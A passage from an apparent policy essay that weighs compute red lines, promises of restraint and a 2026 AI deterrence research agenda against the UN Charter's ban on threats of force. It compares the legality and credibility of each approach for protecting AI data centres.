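The loss may be smaller for those who doubt that a red line would deter the rival. A red line deters only if the declaring state can see the rival cross it. Satellites can find a new data centre, but they cannot count the operations in a training run, and the company can deny the figure. Barnett and Scher think the threat of sabotage alone might keep AI progress slow, but they worry that this depends on rivals seeing into one another's projects. A missile strike on a power station is much harder to hide, so everyone can check whether the retaliation warning has been triggered.

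State X also has to believe that the declaring state would act. William Hartung, an American arms analyst whom 蕃新聞 cites, called it extremely reckless to attack Chinese data centres because they might be used for AGI. He said this could start a war between two nuclear powers. Beijing can reason the same way and conclude that Washington would not take the risk. A promise to fight back after an attack is easier to believe, because the war has already begun. Still, even a small chance of a missile strike might frighten investors away from a site that costs billions of dollars. No government has tried a compute red line, so nobody knows how much deterrence it would add.

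Replacing the compute red line with the open-options statement would make the threat harder to prove, but it would not improve the government's legal position if the government intends to bomb the site. It would also remove much of the clarity that was meant to deter X.

### Offering reassurance

A government that fears an attack on its own AI project can also try reassurance. Patell and Guest propose that the United States make a preventive attack on itself less likely by showing "restraint", meaning that it would decide not to threaten the survival of other countries even if powerful AI made that easy. Such a promise threatens nobody, so it raises no question under Article 2(4).

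A promise of restraint is hard to make believable. An aggressive government could make one, wait until it had an overwhelming advantage, and then break it, because the gains would exceed any damage to its reputation. Leaders also change, and a rival may suspect that even well-meaning ones will change their minds once they hold that much power. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible when rivals are unsure that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States would want to use it. Rivals are currently uncertain about both, which is a good reason to try reassurance before anyone declares a red line.

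CNAS notes that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at their meeting in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. While that channel is open, a government will find it very hard to meet the legal requirement that bombing the other side's data centre be a last resort. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the AI sector more resilient, which is another alternative that requires no threat.

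### The July 2026 agenda

Researchers have also recommended a public declaration that is much easier to defend. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda published in July, drew on advice from more than 20 experts, who put a national AI deterrence strategy among their ten most important priorities. Several of its contributors work at RAND, whose analysts criticised MAIM. The strategy is meant to deter other states from stealing, sabotaging or coercing American AI, whereas MAIM's supporters want to deter them from building AI of their own, so the agenda is closer to the retaliation warning than to the compute red line.

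Their case for the strategy is that most advanced AI belongs to private companies, and that the US government has not said what it would do if a foreign state attacked one of them. A hostile government might therefore conclude that theft or sabotage carries little risk. Gekker and colleagues recommend two documents:

- an internal policy, detailed and largely classified, to guide American agencies
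- a public posture that is "concise and deliberately less specific"

Gekker and colleagues give economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences as examples of responses. Neither is force, so a President could announce either as a response to model theft or sabotage without breaching Article 2(4). They also want the response to be proportionate, and they warn that rigid public commitments could leave the United States with fewer choices or lead to escalation.

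The legal risk lies in the part of the declaration that is meant to stay vague. The listed hostile acts include model theft, sabotage of infrastructure, attacks on supply chains and coercion of staff. Of these, only sabotage about as destructive as a serious military strike could be an armed attack. If a President read out the whole list and added that "nothing is off the table", the statement could be a threat to use force in response to theft, which self-defence does not cover.

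A better draft would state exactly what triggers force and leave the other responses open. The United States might say: "We will defend data centres in our territory against armed attack. Anyone who steals from them or interferes with them will face economic and diplomatic consequences." The details of both responses could stay in the classified document. The drawback is that thieves would learn that the United States will not respond with missiles, but few would have expected it to.

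Proof also matters more once force is involved. Gekker and colleagues write that the United States usually identifies who is behind a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving it to the public. A government can stop trading with a country it merely suspects, subject to its trade agreements. If it claims self-defence, it has to show that the country it struck was responsible for the attack. An internal policy should therefore require a higher standard of evidence for force than for sanctions.

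Gekker and colleagues propose that researchers map the legal authority the United States already has for responding to hostile acts against AI, and the gaps that may need new legislation or executive action. This question concerns American law, and their proposal for a deterrence strategy does not mention the UN Charter. Including the Charter in the research would take little effort, and officials could then check the public wording of a red line against Article 2(4) before a President used it.

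They also see a danger in announcing that AI sites are strategic assets, because this could tell an enemy how valuable and how exposed the sites are. The same government takes a further risk if it adopts a red line against its rivals. If Washington declared the sabotage of American data centres a hostile act that deserves punishment and then threatened to sabotage Chinese ones, Beijing would almost certainly quote the declaration back.
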